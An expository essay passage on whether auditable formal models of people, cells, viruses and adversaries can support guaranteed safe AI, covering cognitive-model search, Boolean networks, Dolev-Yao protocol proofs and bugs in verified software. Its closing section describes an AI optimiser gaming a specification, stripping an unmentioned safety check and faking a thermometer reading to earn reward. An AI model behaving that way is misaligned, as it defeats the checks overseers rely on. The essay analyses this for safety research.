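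To get a more readable program, Wang and colleagues then took the simplest one whose predictive score was within 0.005 of the best. It keeps a table of 27 numbers recording how well each move has done after each combination of the two players' previous moves. Three more numbers track how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The program also gradually discounts old results, learns at different speeds from results that are better or worse than expected, and tends to repeat its last move. A reader can dispute each of these assumptions separately. Wang and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses about how people play, since a program can predict well without working the way people do.

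*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a system that searches for programs that predict planning, learning and memory. The best programs have two to five parameters and are at most about a page long. In the learning task, people chose among three options, and the best option changed every 15 rounds. An established model explains differences between people by how strongly each person reacts to good and bad results, but DisCo found a program that explains them by how quickly people forget options they haven't chosen recently. This gives a testable prediction that people should be slower to return to an option they have ignored for longer.

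DisCo's programs usually scored better than the established models, but Kwon and colleagues did not compare them with a neural network. On the memory task, DisCo's programs beat the standard model when the researchers fitted the models to each person's first 50 answers and predicted the next 50, but the standard model did better when they fitted and scored the models on all the answers together.

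Some candidate programs scored well because they used the choice they were supposed to predict. One added a bonus to whichever option the participant had actually chosen. DisCo normally rejects such programs automatically and removes redundant parameters. In one set of planning runs with both safeguards switched off, the average score improved from 221 to 158 (lower is better), and one run reached 37. Kwon and colleagues think that faults of this kind may explain some of the improvement. When they reran the method of Rmus and colleagues with a different language model, only three of the five final programs for each task passed their checks. This doesn't show that the programs Rmus and colleagues published had the same fault, but it is a reason to read the code before trusting a score.

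It is also a good argument for readable models. In a short program, the bonus for the participant's actual choice is one visible line. If a neural network learned an equivalent trick, there would be no such line, and researchers would have to detect the trick by testing the network's behaviour, as Ding and Liu did by changing the instructions.

Another approach is a *grey-box model*, which combines readable rules with learned components. Ori Plonsky and colleagues' BEAST-GB (2025) feeds the predictions and ingredients of a behavioural theory called BEAST into a learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It won a competition to predict choices between gambles, and also beat neural networks trained on large datasets. This suggests that behavioural theory is still useful when there is plenty of data. However, people can't audit the whole model by reading the theory,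 because the trees determine how much each part of the theory counts in each case.

In small laboratory tasks, then, the best readable models may predict behaviour about as well as the best black boxes. The evidence is recent and covers a narrow range of behaviour. Choosing rock, paper or scissors is much easier to describe than deciding whether to trust a message, and nobody has shown that a page of code could predict that decision as well as a large language model can.

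### When no model predicts well

Black boxes don't always have much of an advantage outside the laboratory either. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families to predict six outcomes when the children were around fifteen, including school grades and eviction. The data contained nearly 13,000 variables covering the time from each child's birth to age nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple regression with four predictors chosen by an expert. They explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only around 5% for the other outcomes.

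This result is only limited good news for readable models, which did almost as well as the complex ones because all the models predicted badly. Better readable models could raise the expressiveness ceiling, but the Fragile Families teams seem to have been close to a different ceiling, the best accuracy any model could reach with the same data. Fudenberg and colleagues call the error that remains at that point *irreducible*.

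How much error is irreducible depends on the information available. In the lottery study, knowing how a student valued other lotteries might help predict the next answer. Centaur benefits from this kind of information when it reads a participant's earlier choices. A fair comparison should therefore give the readable model the same history. A lookup table based on the lotteries alone can't show how much that history improves predictions. The ceiling in the Fragile Families Challenge might also rise with better measurements or data on many more families.

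Many of these scores also concern averages, while a safety guarantee may depend on an unusual person. Prospect theory's 95% measures how closely it predicts the average answer for each lottery. The rock-paper-scissors program describes average play, and Wang and colleagues expect that expert players would track their opponents in more sophisticated ways. Einsiedler also found that, with parameters from earlier research, neither expected utility theory nor disappointment aversion could reproduce the spread of answers among people.

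Even a model that predicts people unusually well can be a weak basis for a proof. According to Live Science, Centaur's accuracy was at most 64%. At that rate, a model whose mistakes are independent will get ten decisions in a row right about 1% of the time. DisCo's best program for the learning task is also often uncertain. Judging by its score, it gave a typical probability of about one half to the option a person chose, compared with one third for guessing.

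In the drying room, therefore, a better forecast of when the worker props the door open would not replace the assumption that the door may be open at any minute. A forecast could help if the specification allows some chance of failure, but its probabilities would have to be right for that worker and stay right after the AI system is installed.

### Should the social world be modelled symbolically anyway?

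In *AI and World Models*, Robert Worden (2026) thinks that safe AI needs a readable model of people, even though current social science can't supply a very accurate one. Worden starts from the idea that engineers can trust a device beyond the cases they have tested only if they have a theory of it simple enough to reason with. Suppose a program multiplies numbers by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know it works for those 120 pairs of numbers, but we have no good reason to trust the next answer. Worden thinks a large neural network is in the same position, because the only complete theory of it is a list of billions of connection weights.

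Worden concludes that the model controlling a neural network can't be a neural network itself, and that engineers should build it with symbolic AI or conventional software so that they can prove general facts about it. The model also has to cover people's social and mental lives, because AI systems can do harm there as well as in the physical world. One of Worden's examples is that people readily believe a chatbot has feelings. To guard against the resulting harms, the model would need to predict what a user will think after reading the chatbot's reply.

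Centaur's trouble with changed instructions fits the first part of this argument quite well. Its good results on many test cases did not guarantee a sensible response to a small change in the task. But engineers can prove bounds on some networks' outputs for a whole range of inputs, so Worden goes too far in saying that nobody can prove any general property of a neural network. Those proofs don't show that a network is right about people, but being symbolic doesn't make a program right about them either.

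Symbolic models can also become too large to read, as Byrnes's example of a billion connections shows. Worden's main evidence that engineers can build the social part is a working computational model of conversation. The model represents what two speakers both take for granted and can identify, for example, who "he" refers to. That is part of understanding people, but it is much easier than predicting whether a lonely user will follow a chatbot's advice.

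Worden admits that theories of the social world have vague limits and that researchers rarely test them systematically against large amounts of data. These theories might even imply that human behaviour is unpredictable. Worden calls a world model with this scope "a daunting research challenge" and suggests using theories that make modest claims. A model built on such theories would spread its probabilities over a wide range of outcomes, so the controller would block more of the AI system's proposed actions.

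This is more realistic than hoping for exact prediction, but a wide spread of probabilities is not always cautious. In rock-paper-scissors, the widest possible spread gives each move a probability of one third. If people really played like that, no opponent, however clever, could beat them more than a third of the time on average. An engineer could use this model to prove that people are safe from exploitation. Yet Wang and colleagues found that two of the hardest computer opponents, which learn a player's habits and play against them, pushed people's win rate below what random play would have achieved. Although the model favours no move, it relies on the strong and false assumption that people have no habits to exploit.

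## How much of biology fits in models that people can check?

In one respect, living things ought to be easier to model than people's choices, because they consist of ordinary matter and physicists know the laws it follows. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, made this argument in a reply to Dickson. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who thinks that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in everyday experience. Exceptions could arise near black holes, for example, or at energies above 10¹¹ electronvolts, but a chemical bond involves fewer than 10 electronvolts. Engineers already use simpler models based on these laws, such as models of fluids and elastic materials, and Omohundro expects AI systems to translate these into proof languages like Lean.

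Dickson argued, in the essay that prompted this reply, that biology has no complete set of rules, that nobody could measure the starting conditions, and that the computation would be far too large. To predict precisely what a new virus does to someone, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterium, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. As for the starting conditions, Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, about a millionth of the organ, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

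If Carroll is right, no unknown force is at work inside a cell, but nobody can work out from that which protein switches on which gene. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that someone who knew quantum field theory, but had never seen water freeze, would have no idea how it freezes under high pressure. Scientists found the useful approximations by studying water. Unlike a simulator of planetary orbits, a model of a cell needs thousands of measured facts as well as the laws of physics, and an auditor must check each fact separately.

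### Simulating the simplest cells

A *whole-cell model* follows the state of an entire cell through time. Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first in 2012, for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They divided the cell's life into 28 processes, such as metabolism and the copying of DNA, modelled each with the mathematics that suited it, and connected the results. The team collected the model's more than 1,900 experimental parameters from over 900 publications, and some came from experiments on other species.

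The review *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that 128 simulated cells agreed with laboratory data on doubling time, chemical composition and gene expression. The model also predicted how much of each protein and RNA message a cell contains. Karr's team had used some of the laboratory data to set the parameters, so part of this agreement is weak evidence. The model was right 79% of the time about whether the bacterium could survive losing a particular gene. However, earlier experiments had classed 382 of the bacterium's 482 protein-coding genes as essential, so guessing "essential" every time would have been right about as often.

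Later work has concentrated on JCVI-syn3.0, a deliberately simplified bacterium. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made it by removing genes from a related species until nearly all the remaining genes were essential. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that when the researchers published the result, 149 of its genes, about 31%, had no known specific function, and 79 of those could not be placed even in a broad category.

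Its successor, JCVI-syn3A, has 493 genes, 452 of which code for proteins. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* listed the functions of 91 of those as unclear. Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues later built a model of the whole cell's chemistry. According to the review *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, annotation or experiment supported 98% of the enzyme reactions, but 30 essential genes still had unknown functions. An annotation is often inferred from a gene's resemblance to a better-known one, so the 98% includes educated guesses. The 30 genes are a good example of Dickson's missing rules, because biologists know that the cell needs them but can't write an equation for what they do.

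Researchers have made more progress with starting conditions. *Generating Chromosome Geometries in a Minimal Cell From Cryo-Electron Tomograms* describes how a team used electron-microscope images of frozen cells to locate the ribosomes, which make proteins, in individual cells. The images weren't enough to determine the chromosome's path, so the team generated many possible paths consistent with the other measurements.

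In 2025 Zane Thornburg, Luthey-Schulten and colleagues simulated the minimal cell's entire cycle in three dimensions, including growth, DNA copying and division. The cycle lasts about 100 minutes, five times as long as the 20 minutes that Dickson cited, which suggests that the limits on computation are less fixed than Dickson implies. The simulated cells matched measurements of doubling time, ribosome numbers and the lifetimes of RNA messages, although the team used microscope images to constrain how the cell grows. But the minimal cell is still one of the simplest known, and a human being has about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

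Models that represent the molecules themselves are at an earlier stage. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) wrote that computers were close to showing how all of a cell's components move. A newer model in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* contains 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules. It is half as wide as a real JCVI-syn3A cell, so it has about an eighth of the volume. It also includes only the small molecules that the simulation method already had parameters for.

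Whole-cell models are unusually easy to audit for their size because each reaction has its own equation and rate. An expert can read the model part by part, and a biochemist who doubts a rate can measure it. But the models are built from best estimates, with no stated limit on how wrong each one could be. If a simulated cell doubles in the right time on average, that is good evidence that the model is roughly right about growth, but much weaker evidence that events the simulation never produced can't happen.

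### Where learned models do better

Black-box models have had their greatest success in biology at predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem whose physics was already known. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape largely determined by their sequence. Simulating the folding atom by atom is usually far too slow. In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a typical error of about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold had learned from more than 100,000 structures measured in laboratories.

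This suggests that knowing the laws isn't enough to make a readable model competitive. It also shows how people can use a model they can't read, because a laboratory can check a predicted structure by measuring the real one. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure. These scores are usually informative, but nobody has proved that they are right for proteins unlike those it was trained on.

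Learned models have done much worse at predicting what happens when someone changes a cell's genes. Several teams have trained large networks, called *foundation models*, on data from millions of cells, hoping they would learn general facts about how genes affect one another. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five of these foundation models and two other deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

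One test used human leukaemia cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the activity of 1,000 genes for the other pairs. Their simplest serious competitor assumed that effects add up:

activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − normal activity,

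with activity on a logarithmic scale. If a gene normally measures 5, and it measures 6 after a change to A and 7 after a change to B, the rule predicts 8 after both. All seven deep-learning models had substantially larger errors than this.

The researchers also tested predictions for changes to single genes that were not changed in the training data. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat predicting the average of the training results every time. The only method that consistently outperformed all the others was a simple linear model trained on similar experiments in another type of cell. Data from the right kind of experiment seems to have mattered more than a large network. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers of the deep-learning models to check their code.

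Other teams have had similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) describe a simple method from Pfizer that beat the best deep-learning models. In *Systema*, a benchmark with ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as three leading models. One of these was GEARS, whose developers had reported in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* that it beat the alternatives on new single-gene changes. Neither of the two baselines they designed for that comparison was the plain average. One predicted no change, and the other passed effects along an inferred network of genes.

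Foundation models do better on the measures used in some newer benchmarks. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that the question is still open and recommends choosing a measure that suits the intended use.

In a safety proof, an important use of a model would be to predict surprises, such as two changes that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 cases, out of a possible 124,000, in which a pair of changes affected a gene's activity in a way that simple addition didn't predict. By definition, the additive rule misses all of them. The deep-learning models were no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicted no change from normal. They rarely predicted that two changes would strengthen each other, and those predictions were usually wrong. The simple rules had lower average error than the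 deep-learning models but didn't explain much biology, so their success does little to show that a readable model can capture how genes interact.

### A readable model that misses nothing

Some biological models don't need exact rates. In a *Boolean network*, each gene is either on (1) or off (0), and a short logical rule determines which state it moves towards. Biologists can often write such rules when they know which genes affect each other but not how strongly or how fast.

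Take three genes that all start off. An outside signal turns on gene 1. Gene 2 turns on if gene 1 is on. Gene 3 turns on if gene 2 is on and gene 1 is off. In symbols,

f₁ = 1, f₂ = x₁, f₃ = (not x₁) and x₂.

Modelers usually update the network one gene at a time or all at once. Either way, it goes from 000 to 100 to 110 and stays there. Gene 3 never turns on, because gene 2 can't turn on before gene 1, and gene 1 blocks gene 3. If gene 3 made a poison, an engineer could use this model to prove that the cell never makes any.

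The proof would be wrong about real cells. *Reconciling qualitative, abstract, and scalable modeling of biological networks* (Paulevé, Kolčák and colleagues, 2020) uses the same circuit as an example because experiments with synthetic versions of it have shown gene 3 turning on for a while. As gene 1 becomes active, it can reach a level high enough to turn on gene 2 but too low to block gene 3. The logical rules were right, but it was a mistake to assume that a gene jumps from off to on with nothing in between.

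Paulevé and colleagues' *most permissive* Boolean networks add two states, rising (↗) and falling (↘). When a gene is in either of these, the rules for other genes may treat it as on or off, and different rules may treat it differently at the same moment. A gene can start to rise if its rule gives "on" under at least one such reading, and start to fall if its rule gives "off" under at least one. A rising gene can become fully on at any time, and a falling one fully off. The example now runs as follows:

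1. Gene 1 starts to rise, which gives ↗00.
2. Gene 2's rule may count gene 1 as on, so gene 2 starts to rise, which gives ↗↗0.
3. Gene 3's rule may count gene 1 as off and gene 2 as on, so gene 3 starts to rise, which gives ↗↗↗.
4. All three genes finish rising, which gives 111.
5. Gene 1 is now fully on, so gene 3 has to fall, and the network ends at 110.

The new model therefore includes the temporary burst of gene 3, which can have lasting effects. In *Variable-Depth Simulation of Most Permissive Boolean Networks*, Roncalli and Paulevé (2022) change the third rule so that gene 3 keeps itself on once it has started. The network can then settle permanently at either 110 or 111, but the usual methods find only 110.

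Paulevé and colleagues proved that this works for every network. A more detailed model *refines* a Boolean network if it follows the same logic while allowing more levels of activity. Suppose levels run from 0 to m, and let β(x) be the set of ways to turn the levels x into on (1) and off (0), where level 0 must count as off, m must count as on, and anything between may count as either. If m = 2, β(012) = {001, 011}. The detailed model may raise gene i only if the gene's Boolean rule gives 1 for some member of β(x), and lower it only if the rule gives 0 for some member. The theorem covers all such models, and differential equations that obey the same condition. If a most permissive network can't reach a state, no refinement can reach it, whatever its speeds and thresholds.

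This is close to what guaranteed safe AI needs from biology. The three-gene model fits on one line, a biologist can dispute each rule, and the proof covers rates that nobody has measured. Verification is also fast. In most biological models, a gene either always activates or always inhibits a particular target, so the time an algorithm needs to determine which states are reachable grows only polynomially with the number of genes. The team's program took less than 50 seconds to find the long-term states that a random network of 100,000 genes could reach. With the usual update rules, biologists can typically check networks of only 50 to 100 genes.

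However, the most permissive model also allows behaviour that a particular cell may not have. Suppose in some cell gene 1 blocks gene 3 at a lower level than it needs to turn on gene 2. Gene 3 will then never turn on in that cell, but the model still allows the burst. Chatain, Haar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Most Permissive Semantics of Boolean Networks* that nobody can remove such extra behaviour without more information. Whenever the model allows a path between two on-or-off states, at least one refinement takes that path, so a stricter model would miss behaviour that some possible cell has. An engineer can rule out the burst by measuring the two thresholds, but this adds a claim for people to check.

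The models still made useful predictions despite the extra behaviour in two published cases that Paulevé and colleagues re-examined. Too much extra behaviour would let every cell turn into every other kind, and the model would then predict nothing. In a model of tumour invasion, the most permissive version gave the same long-term outcomes as the original study for each combination of mutations. In a 101-component model of immune cells, it gave the same map of which cell types can turn into which others. However, these are only two cases, and both were about long-term outcomes, whereas the new method is most likely to add possibilities for temporary bursts.

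Using the method with existing software can take a lot of computation. *A Boolean encoding of the Most Permissive semantics for Boolean networks* (De Chancel, Mossé and colleagues, 2026) translates most permissive networks into ordinary ones so that biologists can analyse them with standard tools. Each gene becomes three on-or-off variables, so a 15-gene model of blood-cell formation grows to 45 variables, and the number of possible states rises from about 33,000 to 35 trillion. GINsim, a popular program, can then no longer work out which states are reachable. The team addresses this by giving in-between states only to selected genes, but the guarantee then depends on someone choosing the right genes.

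The theorem only covers which states are possible, so it can't show that a poison stays below a certain dose or that a harmful outcome is rare. Roncalli and Paulevé offer a way to estimate how often a network reaches each outcome, but they say that the probabilities can't be formally related to a real system. The theorem also assumes that the model's wiring is right. If an unknown fourth gene also turns on gene 3, the real cell is not a refinement of the model and the proof doesn't apply to it. This is a serious worry because even the simplest bacterium has dozens of poorly understood genes.

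### Could anyone prove that a virus can't infect people?

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* applies the idea of a bound to a much harder case. Dickson had argued that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating a whole body. Ammann agrees for precise predictions, such as how many times someone will cough. But a virus has to enter cells to infect a person. Ammann argues that to rule out infection, it would be enough to pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether each pair could bring about entry. Each model would cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres.

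This replaces a simulation of trillions of cells with a long list of small calculations. The patch would be as wide as the half-size model of the minimal cell, so building a detailed picture of one is not out of the question. Whether the argument is sound depends on several assumptions about biology:

- The list of human surface proteins is complete, and covers every type of cell and the variation between people.
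- Checking pairs is enough, so no combination of several molecules allows entry when each pair alone does not.
- Entry always depends on proteins in the way the model describes.
- Each calculation gives a true upper limit on the chance of entry, and not just a best estimate.
- The virus that spreads is still the one that people checked, even after mutations.

Biologists can examine each of these separately, which is an advantage over a black box that labels viruses as safe or dangerous. The fourth is probably the hardest to meet. A structure predictor like AlphaFold can suggest how two proteins fit together, but a good average score doesn't provide an upper limit for a protein that nobody has studied. Even if all five hold, they show only that the virus won't infect human cells. Ammann goes further and says that such a virus isn't virulent, but a product can harm people without infecting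 them, for instance by poisoning them or destroying crops.

A test that is cautious enough to be sound would also block a lot of useful work. Many gene therapies use a modified virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells, so a sound test for cell entry would always reject them. Ammann concedes that the method would rule out some helpful therapies, and that screening for proteins that bind to human cells would catch many useful drugs. Harmless products could also fail by accident. Suppose a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 surface proteins, which makes 30,000 pairs. If the calculation wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000, and these errors are independent, about 95% of harmless viruses will fail.

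Ammann proposes treating a failed test as a warning, not always as a ban. Researchers would develop antibodies that neutralise each flagged protein, store the antibody designs, and refuse to make a sequence only if no antibody works. This would permit more medicine, but the guarantee would then depend on antibodies working in patients and reaching hospitals in time. The original argument was meant to avoid such claims about whole bodies and health systems. Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme is too hard for current technology and presents it as an illustration.

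In a comment on the same essay, Omohundro makes the less ambitious proposal that a biosafety board keep a list of permitted DNA sequences and that synthesis machines make only those. The formal model would not need to contain any biology, because nobody would have to prove that a sequence is harmless. It would only need to describe a machine well enough to show that nobody can make it produce a sequence that isn't on the list. The board could still approve something dangerous by mistake, and researchers would have to wait for permission to make anything new.

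## Can a formal model cover an adversary who looks for what it leaves out?

A DNA synthesis machine that makes only permitted sequences has to withstand people who want it to make forbidden ones. An honest researcher's typing mistakes are random, so they are no more likely to hit a weak point in the machine than anywhere else. Someone who wants a forbidden sequence will look for a weak point and use it every time. Suppose the machine wrongly accepts one request in a billion. With 1,000 random requests a day, it will make that mistake about once in 2,700 years, but an attacker who knows one of the wrongly accepted requests needs only one attempt.

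The (1 − ε)ⁿ guarantee in the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI holds only if ε is an upper limit on the chance that the model is wrong, even when someone is trying to exploit its errors. An error rate measured in ordinary operation does not provide that limit.

Modelers can either predict what an adversary is likely to do, or list everything the adversary could do and prove that no combination of those moves causes harm.

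### Predicting where poachers will strike

Research on *security games* mostly relies on prediction. A defender with limited resources decides how often to guard each target, and an attacker who has watched the defender decides where to strike. In a common model called *quantal response*, the probability that the attacker chooses target i is

exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ),

where uᵢ measures how attractive the target looks. It is usually a weighted sum of the possible gain, the penalty for getting caught and the amount of guarding. If one area scores 1 and the only other area scores 0, the attacker picks the first 73% of the time. An expert can read each weight and dispute it.

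In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), Thanh Nguyen and colleagues compared a behavioural model of this kind with a cautious method that limits the defender's losses when attackers depart from their best move, without predicting what attackers will do. In 11,102 games with 547 people, the defender did significantly better with the behavioural model, though its advantage was smaller when the attackers were security experts.

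Real poachers' behavior was harder to describe with a theory. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017), Debarun Kar and colleagues compared how well 41 models predicted poaching over two years in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. A combination of decision trees predicted attacks better than models similar to quantal response. People can read small decision trees too, so the result is evidence against a particular theory of how poachers choose more than against auditable models. In a one-month field test, rangers who followed the predictions found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares.

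*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2020), by Lily Xu and colleagues, extended this work to three parks in Uganda and Cambodia. Records without poaching outnumbered records with it by up to 200 to 1, and some of the records without poaching were wrong because rangers had missed the snares. The researchers estimated that patrols planned to account for the model's uncertainty would find 30% more snares on average.

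Forecasts like these are useful to rangers, who have to patrol somewhere and lose little if a guess is wrong. But they are a poor basis for a proof, because the poachers in the data were responding to the old patrols and may go elsewhere when the patrols change.

### Proving safety against every combination of moves

The other approach has worked best in cryptography. In 1983, Dolev and Yao, in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, described an attacker by a short list of powers. The attacker, whom they call a saboteur, can do the following:

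- Obtain any message on the network, and block or replace it.
- Start a conversation with any user, under a real or false name.
- Receive messages from any user who starts a conversation.
- Encrypt anything with anyone's public key, and decrypt anything encrypted with the saboteur's own.

Dolev and Yao also assume that the encryption is unbreakable, that nobody can tamper with the directory of public keys, and that each user's decryption key stays private. They make no assumption about what the saboteur is likely to do.

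Write E_X for encryption with user X's public key and D_X for decryption with X's private key. The two cancel out, so D_X E_X M = M for any message M. Now suppose A wants to send B a secret M and receive confirmation that it arrived:

1. A sends B the encrypted text E_B M, with A's name on the outside as sender.
2. B decrypts it and sends M back, encrypted for whoever the outside names as the sender. Here that is E_A M.

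A saboteur Z can read the secret without breaking any encryption. Z intercepts the first message, replaces A's name with Z's own and passes it on. B then follows the rules and replies with E_Z M, which Z can decrypt. In symbols, reading from right to left,

D_Z E_Z D_B E_B M = M.

Dolev and Yao proved that any protocol that only encrypts and decrypts is secure exactly when it meets two conditions. Every message between two users must carry at least one layer of encryption belonging to one of them, and no user may apply their own decryption key in making a reply without also applying their own encryption key. B's reply, E_A D_B, breaks the second condition because it contains D_B but not E_B.

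The protocol becomes secure if the users put names inside the encryption. A sends E_B(MA), which is the secret M followed by A's name, encrypted for B, and B replies with E_A(MB). If Z forwards A's message under Z's own name, B sees that the name inside doesn't match and stops. Z can't change the inner name without decrypting the message. Dolev and Yao proved that this version resists anything the saboteur does, and gave a fast algorithm for checking other protocols that use names. They also showed that encrypting the secret a second time makes the repaired protocol breakable again, although most people would expect an extra layer to help.

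The proof covers infinitely many plans, including ones nobody has thought of, but an auditor only has to read the list of powers and the assumptions. The list deliberately gives the saboteur more power than most real attackers have, since few of them control a whole network. Some of the saboteur's moves also depend on a conversation that may never happen. Useful protocols still pass, so the guarantee isn't vacuous. Unbreakable encryption limits the harm whatever anyone chooses to do, as the cool outside air did in the drying room.

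### What the Wi-Fi proof left out

Most Wi-Fi networks have relied on a security standard called WPA2. When a device joins, it and the router carry out a *handshake* to agree on a fresh key, which they use to encrypt traffic. In 2005 researchers proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with its messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as certain numbers never repeat under the same key.

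In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker who interfered with the handshake could make those numbers repeat, and so read traffic. Every Wi-Fi device they tested was vulnerable to some version of the attack. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that this doesn't contradict the proofs. The key stays secret, consistent with the 2005 theorem, but the proofs didn't model when a device should start using it.

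The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had studied the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at the two together. Green blames this partly on difficulty, because the number of cases grows exponentially as protocols gain parts. A reader replied that a joint proof would have been easy, and would have exposed the flaw, if the standards body had required one.

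Later events suggest that it wasn't so easy. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) note that the full standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and that in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens got around both their own first countermeasures and the official one. Cremers and colleagues built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks, using a Dolev-Yao attacker who can also exploit the repetition of numbers meant to be used only once. The attacks work in their model when it has no countermeasures, but they proved that with certain countermeasures the keys stay secret and the handshake confirms who is taking part.

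The new proof covers a much larger class of attacks than the known ones, which is an advantage over patching each flaw as it appears. But the researchers knew what to add because someone had already broken the system. The original list of the attacker's powers wasn't obviously too short. The missing fact was about how the defenders' own devices behaved, so an auditor who read only the description of the adversary would not have noticed it.

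### Where the flaws in verified software are

Software provides more evidence about omissions because people can compare a proved program with what it does when it runs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

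One system's proof assumed a reliable network, for example, but the program sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. In another, a client could hide extra commands inside an ordinary request. One of the tool bugs made the verifier approve any program, even one that asserted a falsehood, whenever its prover component crashed. The components at fault typically had only a few hundred lines of code.

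Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for errors in the proved protocols, but found none. Over one year, users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 such errors. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Still, proof seems to have removed a kind of mistake that experienced programmers keep making.

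More recent searches have found a similar pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified. The agent received the code without its proofs and documentation, so that it wouldn't know the code was verified. After 105 million test runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code. It found one bug in the archive reader, which nobody had verified, and another in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

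A 156-byte file that lists an enormous size for its data can trigger either bug. The runtime error occurs for only about two dozen of the 18 quintillion sizes the file could list, so random files would almost never reveal it, but attackers deliberately try extreme values.

seL4 (2026), the project behind the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of its code, reported a critical flaw in July. It could crash the whole system and affected every earlier version, including some verified ones. The proofs had assumed that certain operations on the processor's cache were correct. As Heiser (2026) explains, the main proof shows that the kernel's C code implements its specification, and it also takes a small amount of assembly code and the start-up code on trust. The project later audited code outside the proofs, and seL4 thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems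 it fixed.

It is harder to say how often the verified parts are wrong. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Karthikeyan Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years' experience with HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, compared with 135,000 lines that came from verified sources. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library.

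Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) disputes this. The latest version of Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), a paper on libcrux and a related library, lists 13 vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in verified specification and proof code, and included a wrong constant and a false proof. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) adds that the verifier checks a translation of the program, which can differ from the original in ways that affect security.

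AI agents can do much of this work, but the problem remains. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that built verified programs for checking the output of other software. Independent reviews found errors in the specifications, including some in published standards, and a false proof at the interface between two components. Building two checkers for each file format helped, because a mistake in one showed up as a disagreement between them. But almost all the agents ran on the same AI model, so they may miss the same errors.

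### Why optimisation makes omissions more dangerous

An AI system can behave like an attacker without hostile intentions. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines in one verified system to turn off its protection against carrying out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't mention that protection. An AI system rewarded for making the original program faster, as long as it still verified, would have a reason to remove the protection, because checking for duplicate requests takes time.

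The size of the effect depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose 1,000 designs pass the verifier, and the 10 that lack the check are the fastest because they leave it out. Picking a design at random gives a bad one 1% of the time, but picking the fastest gives a bad one every time. The model would then offer no protection, even though it is right about 99% of the designs.

This is a strong argument against treating low average error as a reason to trust a model, but a much weaker one against trusting a sound model. If the proof covers everything the system can really do, a cleverer search won't find an omission to exploit, just as greater intelligence doesn't help Dolev and Yao's saboteur against the repaired protocol. The AI system also needs some way to benefit from an omission. A search that takes place entirely inside the formal model gets no reward for an effect the model leaves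 out, although it may still favour plans that the model rates too highly. A system that learns from the real world can be rewarded for omitted effects. In the drying room, a controller rewarded for fast drying might learn to blow cool air at the thermometer, because a false reading lets it keep the heater on.

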